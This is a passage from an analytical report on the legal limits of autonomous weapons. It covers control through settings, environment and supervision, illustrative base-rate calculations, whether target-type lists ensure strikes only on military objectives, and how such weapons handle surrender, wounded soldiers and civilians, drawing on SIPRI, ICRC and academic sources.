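The user can restrict an autonomous weapon by narrowing the target profile, reducing the area, shortening the operating time or allowing fewer strikes. A no-strike list can also exclude marked places such as schools and hospitals. SIPRI accepts that such settings may sometimes give the user enough assurance at activation, for example if the profile is meant to match only warships or incoming missiles and the user can be reasonably certain that the nature of the target will not change while the weapon operates. SIPRI says the user could not assume this about a bridge without real-time control of its surroundings. It doubts that settings alone could usually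 be enough, because most combat situations change quickly.

**Controlling the environment.** Fences, warning signs, voice warnings and exclusion zones leave B unchanged but prevent some of its strikes. If nobody can reach the crossroads, for example, there will be no bread queue beside the tank. Air-defence crews already use radar and radio to tell civilian aircraft and ships to stay out of the area while the weapon is active.

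**Observing the missing facts.** A supervisor who sees the queue can stop the strike. Of the three methods, only this one adds new information after activation, and it works only if the supervisor can see the fact that matters. Live video may show the queue, but a radar screen that displays the tank as a moving symbol will not. The connection must also be fast enough to stop the strike in time. SIPRI reports delays of milliseconds to minutes between a user's decision and its execution.

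According to SIPRI, operators also monitor a system less closely the more reliable it seems. One supervisor cannot follow the weapon, its targets and the surroundings at once. The study cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. A drone with a single warhead would need three people, and a swarm of twenty such drones would need forty-one. An armed force that buys a swarm to save personnel is unlikely to assign that many people to it.

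The enemy can also jam the link between the weapon and its operator, leaving only the weapon's settings and the controls on its surroundings. Where jamming is likely, SIPRI therefore recommends stricter limits on target type and a fail-safe mechanism.

SIPRI concludes that users will probably need all three types of control in any scenario, in proportions that vary with the circumstances. This is expert judgement that draws on a June 2019 workshop, where participants worked through fictional but realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. Some experts thought better technology could one day overcome the difficulties, while others thought the law would always require human judgement. Both groups accepted the three types of control as a minimum, which gives the conclusion some weight.

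### An invented example: false matches

This example uses made-up figures to show why identical limits can produce very different results. A weapon searches an area for armoured vehicles for two hours and strikes every vehicle that matches its target profile. Civilian vehicles that look like armoured ones to its sensor pass three times an hour, and 2% of them match the profile. Armoured vehicles pass once an hour, and 90% of them match.

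The expected number of wrong strikes is 3 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.12. If wrong matches happen at random and independently, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The expected number of correct strikes is 1 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Wrong strikes therefore make up 0.12 of the 1.92 expected strikes, or about 6%.

Suppose the enemy has withdrawn most of its armour, so that real targets appear only 0.02 times an hour. The area, the window, the profile and the sensor are unchanged. The weapon still makes 0.12 wrong strikes on average, but only 0.036 correct ones, so 77% of its strikes now hit civilian vehicles.

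Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. When a detector's target becomes rare, most of its alarms are false, even though the detector works as well as before. Article 36 also notes that the chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. A commander who knows from testing that 2% of look-alikes match the profile still does not know what share of the strikes will hit the wrong target, because that also depends on how many tanks are there. Commanders often send the weapon to find that out.

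The table shows what happens to the original case when one thing changes at a time.

| Change | Expected wrong strikes | Chance of at least one | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 11% | 6% |
| Window cut to 30 minutes | 0.03 | 3% | 6% |
| Area doubled, with twice the traffic of both kinds | 0.24 | 21% | 6% |
| Real targets fall to 0.02 an hour | 0.12 | 11% | 77% |
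| Only 0.2% of look-alikes match | 0.012 | 1% | 0.7% |
| Barriers turn back 95% of look-alikes | 0.006 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| A supervisor stops 80% of wrong strikes and no correct ones | 0.024 | 2% | 1% |

A shorter window reduces the number of wrong strikes but not their share of all strikes, because it reduces correct strikes in the same proportion. A commander who cuts the window to thirty minutes and then needs four activations to destroy the same number of tanks is back at 11%. Lowering that share requires a more selective profile, fewer civilian vehicles or a person who can intervene. The table leaves out the real tanks that a more selective profile would miss.

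Limiting the number of strikes also gives little protection when tanks are scarce. If the weapon can strike only once, the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle in the original case falls from 11% to about 5%, because it will usually have used its strike on a tank before a civilian vehicle triggers it. When tanks are scarce, the chance stays at about 11%, because the weapon seldom encounters a tank first.

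Small risks also add up. An army that activates this weapon twenty times under the original conditions should expect two or three wrong strikes, and the chance of at least one is 91%. Each commander may see only the 11% risk from a single activation, but the headquarters that approved the weapon for general use can foresee the cumulative risk.

### How a survey ages

The example assumes that the commander knows how much civilian traffic there is. The commander learns this from a survey, which goes out of date, and a simple model shows how quickly.

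Suppose, again with invented figures, that a survey finds an area empty of civilians, and that civilians then arrive at random, once every five hours on average, and stay. The chance that the area is still empty after t hours is e^(−t/5), which is 95% after fifteen minutes and 67% after two hours. By the end of a two-hour window, the commander's main assumption has a one-in-three chance of being false, even though the weapon has kept to all its limits.

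The chance is below 1% after a full day, so a rule that limited only the window's length would not address the risk of opening it late.

In this model, the chance that an area stays empty depends only on the arrival rate multiplied by the time, so a smaller area can make up for a longer window. If the 0.2 arrivals an hour come along one road, an area with five such roads will have one arrival an hour, and its chance of still being empty will fall to 67% after 24 minutes instead of two hours.

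States have not agreed on how old an assessment may be. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the dominant view is that there is no general answer, but that the assessment must be made closer to the strike the more the surroundings change and the likelier civilians are to be present. This is consistent with the model, in which doubling the arrival rate halves the time a survey stays equally reliable. Those who reject a duty to keep reassessing after activation say that users have to take only the precautions that are feasible at the time, but they do not make clear whether "the time" means activation or the weapon's arrival in the target area.

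### What the calculations hide

Both calculations assume that events are independent, but people fleeing a battle often travel together. Suppose the same number of look-alikes comes in convoys of ten identical trucks, and either all or none of the trucks in a convoy match the profile. The expected number of wrong strikes is still 0.12. The chance of any wrong strike falls to about 1%, but the weapon would then destroy all ten trucks. A commander who looked only at the average, or only at the chance of an error, would miss the risk of destroying ten trucks at once.

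The 2% figure is also uncertain because it has to come from tests, which may not cover every object the weapon encounters. Article 36 warns against testing a heat-based profile only on certain armoured vehicles and then telling commanders that the weapon targets only armoured vehicles. If nobody tested the local model of farm truck, the real rate for that truck could be as high as 100%. Machine learning makes this harder to check, because the objects that wrongly trigger the weapon may look nothing like the target to a person.

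The rates also change during an operation. Shelling drives families onto the roads, and tank crews who learn that a drone is overhead hide their vehicles or put out decoys. The attack itself can therefore increase the number of look-alikes and reduce the number of real targets, which moves the commander from the 6% case towards the 77% case. The original survey may also have missed someone.

Finally, the example counts every strike on an armoured vehicle as correct, but some would be unlawful because the crew was surrendering or the harm to people nearby was excessive. A few of the "wrong" strikes might be lawful, if the enemy was using the civilian-looking vehicle to carry troops. Similarly, one civilian arriving somewhere in the area does not make every later strike unlawful. The calculations measure how often the sensor is wrong and how quickly information goes out of date, and the commander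 still has to apply the law to the results.

### Open sea, fenced site and town

SIPRI lists four features of the weapon's surroundings that determine which controls are needed and which are possible. Predictability is how far the user can tell in advance what will be there. Observability is how well the user can watch the area before and during the attack. Controllability is whether the user can keep protected people out. The fourth feature is how far an adversary can interfere.

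**The open sea** is usually the most favourable of the three settings. There are few civilians, they travel in vessels that radar can detect, and a state can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships to stay out. The ICRC notes that a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of enemy submarine is less likely to respond to a merchant ship, and a warship remains a military objective wherever it goes. If one civilian vessel enters the area every fifty hours on average, an area found empty has a 96% chance of still being empty after two hours. That chance drops to 62% after a day, so a weapon that waits for weeks cannot rely on the original survey. A commander should not treat a busy strait or fishing ground as open sea, because it has far more traffic.

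**A fenced site** is favourable only because people make it so. Suppose troops put a barrier around an airfield, post guards and activate a weapon against vehicles inside. The fence keeps out most of the civilian vehicles that might match the target profile, and the guards can see whether it is still intact. The guarantee lasts only as long as the fence stays intact and the guards remain. Article 36 points out that fences around minefields have decayed and monitors have had to flee while the mines stayed active. A weapon that shuts itself down when the guards leave would avoid some of these problems. Article 36 also objects that fencing puts the burden on civilians to keep away. The fence also doesn't protect soldiers inside it who are wounded or want to surrender.

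**A town** is the hardest case. Civilians and fighters use the same streets, buildings block the view, and a commander can seldom clear an area or keep it clear. If one civilian enters the area every minute on average, the chance that it is still empty falls to 95% after about three seconds and to 67% after 24 seconds, and no practical time window is that short. Even with a perfect target profile, a correct strike on a tank can kill people next door or cut off the water supply to a hospital. SIPRI concludes that where targets are among concentrations of civilians and circumstances can change quickly, the user cannot foresee the effects from planning assumptions alone. It calls for limits on area and time together with real-time supervision for as long as the weapon operates. The ICRC would not allow autonomous weapons in such places.

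The type of target can still make a difference in a town. Some armoured vehicles carry an active protection system, which detects an incoming rocket and fires at it automatically. Very few civilian objects resemble a rocket flying towards a tank, and the system works only in the space around the vehicle, so a false match is unlikely. However, the interception could injure anyone standing too close. The crew may be able to see whether anyone is, and SIPRI notes that they can switch the system off if the surroundings make it dangerous.

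## Can a list of permitted target types ensure that only military objectives are struck?

A list of permitted target types restricts an autonomous weapon to military objectives only if every object of a listed type that the weapon might encounter is a military objective at the moment of the strike. An incoming rocket is easy to classify because it is a weapon already attacking someone. Most listed types, such as a model of truck or a kind of radar, are harder to classify.

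### The two tests for a military objective

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time.

"Nature" means the object's intrinsic character, which is enough for a missile launcher to pass the contribution test. A hill overlooking a supply road may pass because of its location. "Use" refers to what people are doing with the object now, so a hotel qualifies while troops are staying there. "Purpose" refers to what the enemy intends to do with the object, so a bridge may qualify when a column is about to cross it.

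In *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law*, a report by an International Law Association study group, Gill, Geiß and colleagues (2017) explain that an object's contribution to military action must be closely linked to the fighting. The object need not be military in character, so fuel plants and power grids can qualify. They also suggest that an object might pass the contribution test but fail the advantage test. For example, internet cables and routers carry military traffic, but if an attacker destroys one, the data may immediately take another path, in which case the attacker gains no military advantage.

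Both tests apply to the situation at the time of the attack, so Gill and colleagues reject any "sweeping or anticipatory classification" of objects, which would remove the duty to keep checking a proposed target. A list of permitted target types looks like such a classification. The ICRC repeats this objection in its position paper but makes an exception, "to some extent", for objects that are military by nature. The value of a type list depends largely on how broad that exception is.

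A target profile describes physical properties, so it can identify objects that are military objectives by nature much better than those that become military objectives through their use or purpose. Objects that qualify because of their location pose less of a problem, since a commander who wants to hit a particular hill already knows where it is and does not need a weapon to search for it.

### A submarine, a truck and a bus

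The enemy submarine in the ICRC's example is suitable for a list of permitted target types because merchant ships are less likely to match its signature and it remains a warship wherever it goes. Utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over are less suitable, because fleeing civilians may be driving similar trucks and the army may stop using a truck at any time.

The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time. The weapon may strike the bus the commander had in mind, but after the soldiers have got off. A shorter time window helps, because the bus's use has less time to change. A shorter window does little about the truck if civilian trucks are on the road from the start, because in that case the commander is wrong about which vehicle will trigger the weapon.

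Even watching the bus would not always show whether it is a military objective. An empty bus on its way to collect another platoon may be one by purpose, whereas an empty bus returning to its depot probably is not. The two look the same on video, so an observer would have to know the enemy's plans to tell them apart. The ICRC considers the cues to such intentions too varied and context-dependent for a generalised target profile.

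This is why the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, a restriction that governments dropped from their draft in 2026. The ICRC claims only that these objects carry a "significantly lower risk" of turning out to be civilian when the weapon strikes. The restriction would also rule out some lawful targets, such as ordinary camera drones that soldiers fly to direct artillery, which are military objectives by use rather than by nature.

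### Which objects are military by nature

A list of permitted target types works only if governments agree on what it includes. The ICRC lists enemy weapons, military radars, tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. A 2009 Harvard University manual on air and missile warfare, which Gill and colleagues discuss, has a longer list that includes military depots, ministries of defence and armaments factories, and explicitly excludes medical transport.

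Most of the experts who drafted the manual also accepted that some objects, including railway lines, bridges, power stations and oil depots, become military by nature only in certain circumstances. The ICRC objected that an object's nature is inherent and cannot be temporary. In its view, these objects can be military objectives only through their use, purpose or location.

If a treaty said only "military objectives by nature", a government that agreed with the manual's majority could put bridges and oil depots back on its list. Even targets whose classification is undisputed can be poorly suited to an autonomous weapon. A ministry of defence, for example, is an office building, often in the middle of a capital city. A rule that named categories with distinctive signatures, such as warships, which have few civilian look-alikes, would leave less room for argument.

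### Is a tank always a lawful target?

Some lawyers regard military equipment as almost always a lawful target. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein argues that destroying an object that makes an effective contribution to military action will "almost automatically" offer a definite military advantage. If so, the advantage test adds very little. Gill and colleagues report that their group rejected this argument for objects that qualify by location, purpose or use, but that its members disagreed about objects that are military by nature.

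Most participants at the Stockholm workshop that Bruun and colleagues organised seemed to think that the military status of such objects never changes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, takes a similar position on wars between regular armies. It argues that telling lawful from unlawful targets among equipment is "a rather straightforward exercise in object recognition", and that attackers may strike a recognised tank or fighter jet in most cases. They must still limit the danger to nearby civilians.

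Military equipment can be a lawful target even when it is not in action. Gill and colleagues note that a military aircraft in a hangar remains a military objective. Destroying a tank in reserve helps the attacker because the tank could join the fighting later.

However, a military object can lose its status. Gill and colleagues give the example of a deserted barracks that now houses refugees, which is no longer a military objective unless its location or intended future use makes it one. The same reasoning applies to a tank in a museum. Without a working engine or gun, it contributes nothing to the war, though it would become a target again if the army repaired it and sent it to the front.

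Damaged and abandoned equipment is harder to classify. Destroying a tank that has lost a track offers a definite advantage if enemy engineers can tow it away tonight, but destroying a burnt-out hull offers none unless soldiers are using it as cover. Attackers also gain nothing by destroying a tank that their own side has captured, but a weapon that recognises only the model would still strike it. The problem is worse where both armies use the same model.

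A wrecked tank that fails the military advantage test is legally a civilian object, because that category includes everything that is not a military objective. Striking an empty wreck again may hurt nobody, but it could endanger people nearby, such as villagers collecting scrap metal. A tank is therefore not always a lawful target, though strikes on wrecks are probably a smaller threat to civilians than a list that permits utility trucks.

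Military ambulances are a more serious exception. Some armies build them on the same chassis as their armoured personnel carriers, so the two may have nearly the same shape and engine heat. The law protects the ambulance, its medical staff and the wounded inside, as long as the enemy does not use the vehicle to fight. A radar or heat sensor may not detect a red cross painted on its side. A list that permits "armoured personnel carriers" could therefore lead to attacks on ambulances, even though the list includes only military objectives by nature.

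Some radars serve both soldiers and civilians. A military air-defence radar that also helps to guide airliners is still a military objective by nature, and the danger to the airliners falls under the proportionality rule. A civilian air-traffic radar that passes its data to the air force is a military objective by use, and only while it shares that data. A missile that homes in on radar signals detects the transmission but not who receives the data.

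A missile that homes in on radar signals has one advantage over a weapon that looks for shapes, because the signal is some evidence of what the radar is doing now. The path of an incoming missile is even better evidence of current activity. A tank, however, has much the same outline with or without a crew. A heat-based profile might exclude a cold wreck, but not an ambulance with its engine running. It also would not reveal that a crew had climbed out to surrender, after which they are no longer lawful targets, even though the tank may still be one.

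A commander can investigate many of these exceptions beforehand. Intelligence staff may know where the old wrecks are, which roads the ambulances take and whether a radar serves an airport, and can draw the operating area to exclude them. If the list included utility trucks, they would have to know what every truck on the road was carrying. Restricting the list to military objectives by nature still requires the commander to exercise judgement, but leaves far fewer facts to establish.

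### One target or a whole class

Even if a type list contains only military objectives, an attack that relies on it may be indiscriminate. The attacker must direct an attack at "a specific military objective", and lawyers disagree about whether a class such as "enemy tanks" is specific enough.

Lawyers have traditionally taken "a specific military objective" to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified, according to Bruun and colleagues. This meaning does not fit a weapon whose user approves only a type of target. The experts in Stockholm agreed that a specific military objective is narrower than a "goal" or a "mission", but not on how much narrower. Some thought it could be a class of objectives or a particular group of targets, which would allow a commander to send a weapon to destroy whichever tanks it finds.

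Others pointed to Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol, which forbids attackers from treating several clearly separate military objectives as a single one. Under their reading, sending one weapon against several distinct targets in the same mission could be unlawful.

The second group's argument has limits. Article 51(5)(a) concerns bombardment in cities, towns, villages and other areas with a similar concentration of civilians, so it does not apply to warships on the open sea. It also deals with attackers who bombard a whole area because it contains several targets, whereas a weapon that detects each tank separately may not hit the space between them. A strict reading of "specific" would also cast doubt on the legality of the defensive guns that ships have carried for decades, since nobody has identified a particular missile when the crew switches the gun to automatic.

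The broad reading also sets no obvious limit on the size of the class, which is a weakness. If "tanks" is specific enough, a commander might argue that "vehicles" is as well. The United States told other governments in 2019 that an autonomous function could select specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating it. Bruun and colleagues describe the US position as accepting some uncertainty about when and where the weapon strikes if it keeps to its target profile and a set area. That position does not settle how general the profile may be.

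The ICRC's test, that every possible strike must be lawful, can be used to judge a class of targets without settling what "specific" means. Enemy warships in a closed area of sea may well pass, but utility trucks on a road that civilians also use would not.

The dispute also affects how the law treats mistaken strikes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that using an anti-tank weapon could still be lawful in an area where some civilian construction vehicles match its target profile, if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage. On this reasoning, the loss of an excavator is incidental harm from an attack on tanks.

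The ICRC, however, would call the attack indiscriminate if such vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon. It treats each engagement as a separate attack, so in its view the excavator is itself the object of an attack, and the value of destroying tanks elsewhere cannot justify hitting it.

The article is right that an autonomous weapon might hit fewer excavators than the alternatives. This is a good reason to choose it over a less accurate weapon, but the ban on indiscriminate attacks has no exception for attackers who lack a better weapon. The ICRC's standard is also imprecise because it does not state how likely a false trigger must be before a commander should "reasonably" expect it.

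### Objects in doubt

The Protocol's presumption of civilian use covers any object that normally serves civilian purposes. Article 52(3) names homes, schools and places of worship only as examples, so the presumption can also apply to a civilian bus or truck. It does not apply to a tank, so an attacker who is in doubt about one has only the general duty to assess the indications.

The United States, which has not ratified the Protocol, long opposed such a presumption. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, Colonel Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, argued that it put the whole burden on the attacking force. An earlier edition of the Pentagon's law of war manual warned that defenders might exploit the presumption by mixing military objectives with civilians, which would put more civilians at risk.

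The Pentagon changed its position in July 2023. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a much fuller discussion of how to determine whether a person or object is a lawful target. The Debrief reported that the new edition of the manual describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

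This wording helps explain when a type list can be enough. Identifying an object as a tank is itself evidence that it is a military objective, but identifying it as a particular model of utility truck provides almost no evidence either way. A commander who lists that model therefore treats every such truck as military without evidence about any of them, which is the opposite of what the presumption requires.

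The commander has no particular truck to assess, so must ask before activating the weapon whether the objects that might match the profile would leave a careful attacker in doubt about whether they are military objectives.

A match threshold, the degree of similarity at which the weapon treats an object as a target, resolves only part of that doubt. Suppose the software scores vehicles from 0 to 1 and the weapon strikes at 0.9 or above. If the profile is for tanks, raising the threshold to 0.99 should prevent some strikes on tractors, though the weapon will also miss more tanks. If the profile is for utility trucks, a higher threshold makes it more certain that the vehicle is that model of truck, but doesn't resolve the doubt about who is inside.

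IHL also sets no standard for how accurately a weapon must tell lawful from unlawful targets, according to Bruun and colleagues, who report that the acceptable level depends on the context. At their workshop, most if not all participants agreed that programmers might be able to encode "doubt", so that the weapon does not fire in unclear cases. They wanted this only as a fail-safe in addition to human judgement.

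Designers could also give the weapon profiles of things it must not strike. A weapon might attack anything with the heat pattern of a military vehicle unless it also detects a medical emblem. Article 36 objects that this protects only what the sensors can recognise, whereas the law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. Under such a system, civilians would have to make themselves recognisable to the weapon. Article 36 also warns that the emblems' status could weaken once people know that displaying one may stop a strike.

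The objection is strongest when a commander relies on such exclusions instead of finding out who is in the area. If a weapon already attacks only military objectives by nature, adding an emblem detector as an extra check could prevent strikes on ambulances, although it would miss any whose emblem was covered in mud.

### Wrong object or wrong status

A type list can therefore fail in two ways. The weapon may mistake an excavator for a tank, or it may correctly identify a truck as a permitted type when the truck is full of civilians. The ICRC's account of weapon performance covers both. The sensor must detect the right information, the software or fuse must respond to it correctly, and the strike must be accurate. The target profile must also match the legal definition of a military objective, which engineers cannot achieve by improving the other three.

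The table uses invented figures to show how much this matters. It compares a weapon that hits the intended type of object 95% of the time with one that does so 99% of the time. The share of strikes that hit a lawful target is the share that hit an object of the intended type, multiplied by the share of those objects that are military objectives at the time. This assumes that an object of the wrong type is never a lawful target.

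| Permitted target | Share of that type that are lawful targets | Lawful strikes at 95% recognition | Lawful strikes at 99% recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks at an active front | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Tanks on a battlefield full of wrecks | 70% | 67% | 69% |
| Utility trucks on a shared road | 20% | 19% | 20% |

Better recognition helps at the active front, where the sensor causes most of the remaining errors. It makes almost no difference on the shared road, where even perfect recognition would leave four in five strikes unlawful. A commander could reduce that share only by taking trucks off the list, keeping civilian trucks off the road or having someone check each truck before the strike.

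Tests on a firing range cannot measure how many objects of a permitted type will be lawful targets at a given place and time. The weapon's records cannot show whether a particular target was lawful either. If the weapon struck a truck full of civilians, the records would show a correct match with a permitted target type, and investigators would need other evidence to find out who had been inside.

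## Can a bounded weapon spare people who surrender, are wounded or are civilians?

A tank that is a lawful target will usually still be one an hour later, but a soldier can gain legal protection within seconds by surrendering. This is a large part of why the ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons that attack objects but ban those that attack people.

### Same place, same hour, same uniform

Enemy soldiers are lawful targets even when they pose no immediate threat. They are protected from attack only when they are hors de combat through capture, surrender or incapacity. Medics and chaplains are protected even though they belong to the armed forces, and civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

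Suppose a commander confines an autonomous weapon to one stretch of trench, from 06:00 to 06:30, and to people who wear the enemy's uniform and carry rifles. At 06:10 a soldier in the trench is firing at the commander's troops. At 06:12 a shell splinter knocks the soldier unconscious. The soldier is still inside the area and time limits, in enemy uniform and with a rifle close by, but attacking the soldier would now be unlawful.

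A shorter time window makes such changes less likely, but it does not protect soldiers who were already wounded when it began, unless somebody checked for them.

The ICRC concludes that users should limit autonomous weapons to targets whose legal classification is unlikely to change between activation and strike. It considers this condition difficult, if not impossible, to meet when the targets are people, because human movement and behaviour in war vary endlessly.

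### What counts as surrender

The legal scholar Russell Buchan, whose 2018 study of state practice the ICRC cites, reduces the rule of surrender to three questions. Has the person done something that clearly shows an intention to stop fighting? Could the opposing force reasonably be expected to notice this act in the circumstances? Has the person submitted unconditionally to the captor's authority?

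Many military manuals accept laying down weapons and raising both hands as a sign of surrender. Running away does not signal surrender, so an attacker may fire on retreating troops. The accepted gesture also varies, because a soldier caught by surprise may raise both arms while still carrying a weapon.

States disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States, Canada and Côte d'Ivoire treat it as a request to talk. The British manual gives both meanings, depending on who displays the flag and when. During the battle for Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender, and Argentine fire killed them. The shots may have come from other Argentines who did not know about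 the flag. A sensor that reliably detected white flags would therefore not establish whether the people behind them had surrendered.

The answer to Buchan's second question depends on what an attacker can reasonably see. A unit attacking at speed in the dark may miss a surrender without breaking the law. A commander who has the enemy pinned down may have time to look through binoculars or night-vision goggles, and should do so if there is time.

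Surrendering means continuing to submit to the captor after the first gesture. Captors may order people to kneel, lie down or come forward, and anyone who refuses a reasonable order may lose protection. Most weapons cannot give such orders or take prisoners. Sparrow (2015) warns in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that soldiers could surrender to a machine, wait until it left and, after a reasonable time, legitimately rejoin the fight. Their enemies might then come to regard every surrender to a machine as a trick.

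The ICRC is also concerned about movements that look alike. A soldier who is putting down a weapon before raising both hands is not a lawful target, but may briefly produce sensor data similar to that of a lawful target who is about to shoulder a weapon and shoot.

### The wounded and the unconscious

Wounded people do not have to signal anything to be protected. According to the ICRC, they may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to seek medical care. That movement could look like an advance to a sensor.

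*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that a badly wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target, because Article 41 protects the wounded only if their wounds leave them unable to defend themselves. Detecting blood or a missing limb would therefore not be enough to establish that a soldier is protected. Detecting stillness would not be enough either, since a person lying motionless behind a rifle may be unconscious or taking aim.

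### Civilians who join the fighting

Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities can depend on their reasons, so two civilians who act in the same way can have different legal protection. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Someone who steals them for personal gain is not taking a direct part in hostilities and stays protected from attack. Someone who steals them to help the enemy is taking a direct part, and soldiers may attack that person for as long as the participation lasts.

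Guards at the base may not know the thief's motive either, but they can shout a challenge, watch where the thief goes or ask whether anyone knows the person. A commander who sets a weapon to attack armed people crossing the fence has decided in advance to attack any armed thief who crosses it, without any of these checks.

Buchan takes the words "for such time" to cover preparing a hostile act, carrying it out and its immediate aftermath. A commander cannot enter that period as a time window. On the conventional view, a farmer who plants a roadside bomb at night and returns to the fields in the morning is protected again by then. But some states claim a right to attack a civilian who does this repeatedly, even between the hostile acts. Members of an organised armed group who have a lasting combat role may be attacked at any time, much like soldiers. The weapon's user would therefore have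 to know each person's history as well as what they are doing now.

Uniforms make it much easier to tell soldiers from civilians in wars between regular armies. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that an autonomous weapon could do this by recognising the enemy's uniform, which it says machines can already do. The argument is plausible for civilians in such wars, but much weaker in civil wars, where many fighters have no uniform. Recognising uniforms also does not protect a uniformed soldier who has surrendered.

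### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, focuses on that soldier in an article about ethics rather than law. For the sake of argument, Sparrow assumes that autonomous weapons can reliably distinguish military from civilian objects, then asks whether they could still go wrong.

Sparrow first argues that detecting a soldier is easier than detecting a surrender. A weapon might identify enemy troops by detecting a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To recognise surrender, it would also have to identify what those people were doing, such as leaving cover or dropping their weapons.

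Because the signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, Sparrow thinks that recognising surrender means recognising what people intend. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control, and they intend the enemy to see this. They also intend to make it so plain that failing to see it would be negligent or unreasonable. When they have all these intentions, the signal itself turns them from lawful targets into protected people.

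Some soldiers pretend to surrender and then attack when the enemy lowers its guard, which is a form of unlawful treachery called perfidy. They could easily trick a weapon that spared everyone with raised hands, but if the weapon then began ignoring raised hands, it would kill people who had really surrendered.

Sparrow considers three standards for how well the weapon must recognise surrender. It could match what human soldiers actually achieve, match soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or come close to perfection. People who mainly want to reduce the harm of war should accept the first standard, because a weapon that meets it would kill no more surrendering soldiers than people do. Those who think a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked should insist on at least the second. Sparrow does not choose between the standards, but in 2015 he expected that machines might take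 years or decades to meet even the lowest. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, which somewhat weakens the argument about perception but has less effect on the argument about intentions.

Sparrow then tests several ways around the problem:

- **Human permission.** A person could approve each attack, but the weapon would then no longer be autonomous and could not strike when the enemy jams its link.
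- **Harmless or active targets.** The weapon could attack only unmanned machines, or only troops who are firing. Sparrow thought this would sacrifice much of its military value, because troops would learn to stop shooting when it was near.
- **Surrender beacons.** Every unit could carry a transmitter that tells weapons to hold their fire. Regular armies might manage this, but militias probably would not, and a soldier with a broken beacon would have no way to surrender.
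- **Suitable settings.** Armed forces could use such weapons only where surrender is easy to recognise or hardly arises, such as against submerged submarines. Sparrow considers this the most promising option.

Many drones now fly over the front in Ukraine, and a weapon that attacks only unmanned machines would be very useful there. The objection to limiting a weapon to such targets is therefore much weaker than it used to be.

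Sparrow distinguishes a "tight leash" from a "long leash" for weapons that cannot recognise surrender. A heavy torpedo is on a tight leash, even though it may run for as long as forty minutes. If its target surrenders in that time, the sinking is a tragedy, but the person who fired is not to blame, because the ship was a lawful target at launch. An undersea drone that hunts all military shipping across a wide area is on a long leash. When it finds a ship, no person has checked whether the ship has surrendered, and the drone cannot check.

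Limits on area, time and number of targets bring an autonomous weapon closer to what Sparrow calls a tight leash, but they are not enough on their own. Sparrow also requires the possible targets to be under direct observation at launch. A weapon limited to thirty minutes over a small trench is therefore not on a tight leash if no one has looked at the trench.

Sparrow is undecided about giving a weapon a long leash. If the chance of hitting a surrendered target is low enough, perhaps the user may accept responsibility for that risk. But a low average risk may not be enough if each person in danger is owed a separate precaution. Sparrow also still has the intuition that it is wrong to launch a weapon that might strike months later, whether or not its target has surrendered by then.

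### Shells cannot see surrender either

Artillery shells and missiles cannot recognise a white flag, and nobody considers them unlawful for that reason. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* bases the strongest reply to the critics on this fact. Article 41 protects only people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise from the information reasonably available, as hors de combat. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at people before shooting, so they must spare some wounded soldiers whom a pilot or a distant gunner could lawfully hit.

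The reply also relies on the word "clearly". People who want to surrender must make their intention plain, and their opponents need not guess. Buchan agrees that the burden lies with those surrendering, and adds that attackers have no general duty to offer a chance to surrender before they open fire, even when the enemy's position is hopeless.

The one express exception is in Article 42, which requires that aircrew who parachute from an aircraft in distress have a reasonable opportunity to surrender after they land in enemy territory, unless it is apparent that they are engaging in a hostile act. A weapon released against everyone in uniform in the area where they land would not give them that opportunity. Buchan thinks human rights law may create a wider duty in some civil wars, where a state has firm control of the situation, but the case law is contradictory.

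Not every weapon has to be able to recognise surrender by itself, because the rule against attacking people who surrender binds the attackers, and they may rely on their own observation. This argument is less convincing when they have set up the attack so that nobody is observing.

Choosing a long-range weapon changes what an attacker "should" recognise, as the case of artillery shows, but it does not entitle the attacker to ignore what people can see. During the Iraq War, the crew of an American Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them. *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), written by two American military law teachers for Articles of War, joins others in rejecting such a flat rule and argues that soldiers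 can sometimes surrender to an aircraft that has no means of taking them into custody.

A commander whose weapon sends back no video is not necessarily in a better legal position than that helicopter crew. Read alone, the words "should be recognized" might seem to favour the commander, who had nothing to see, but attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not protected, as Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) notes. If a drone with a camera and an operator could have done the same job, verification was feasible and the commander gave it up. If jamming ruled out every such drone, the commander's defence is stronger.

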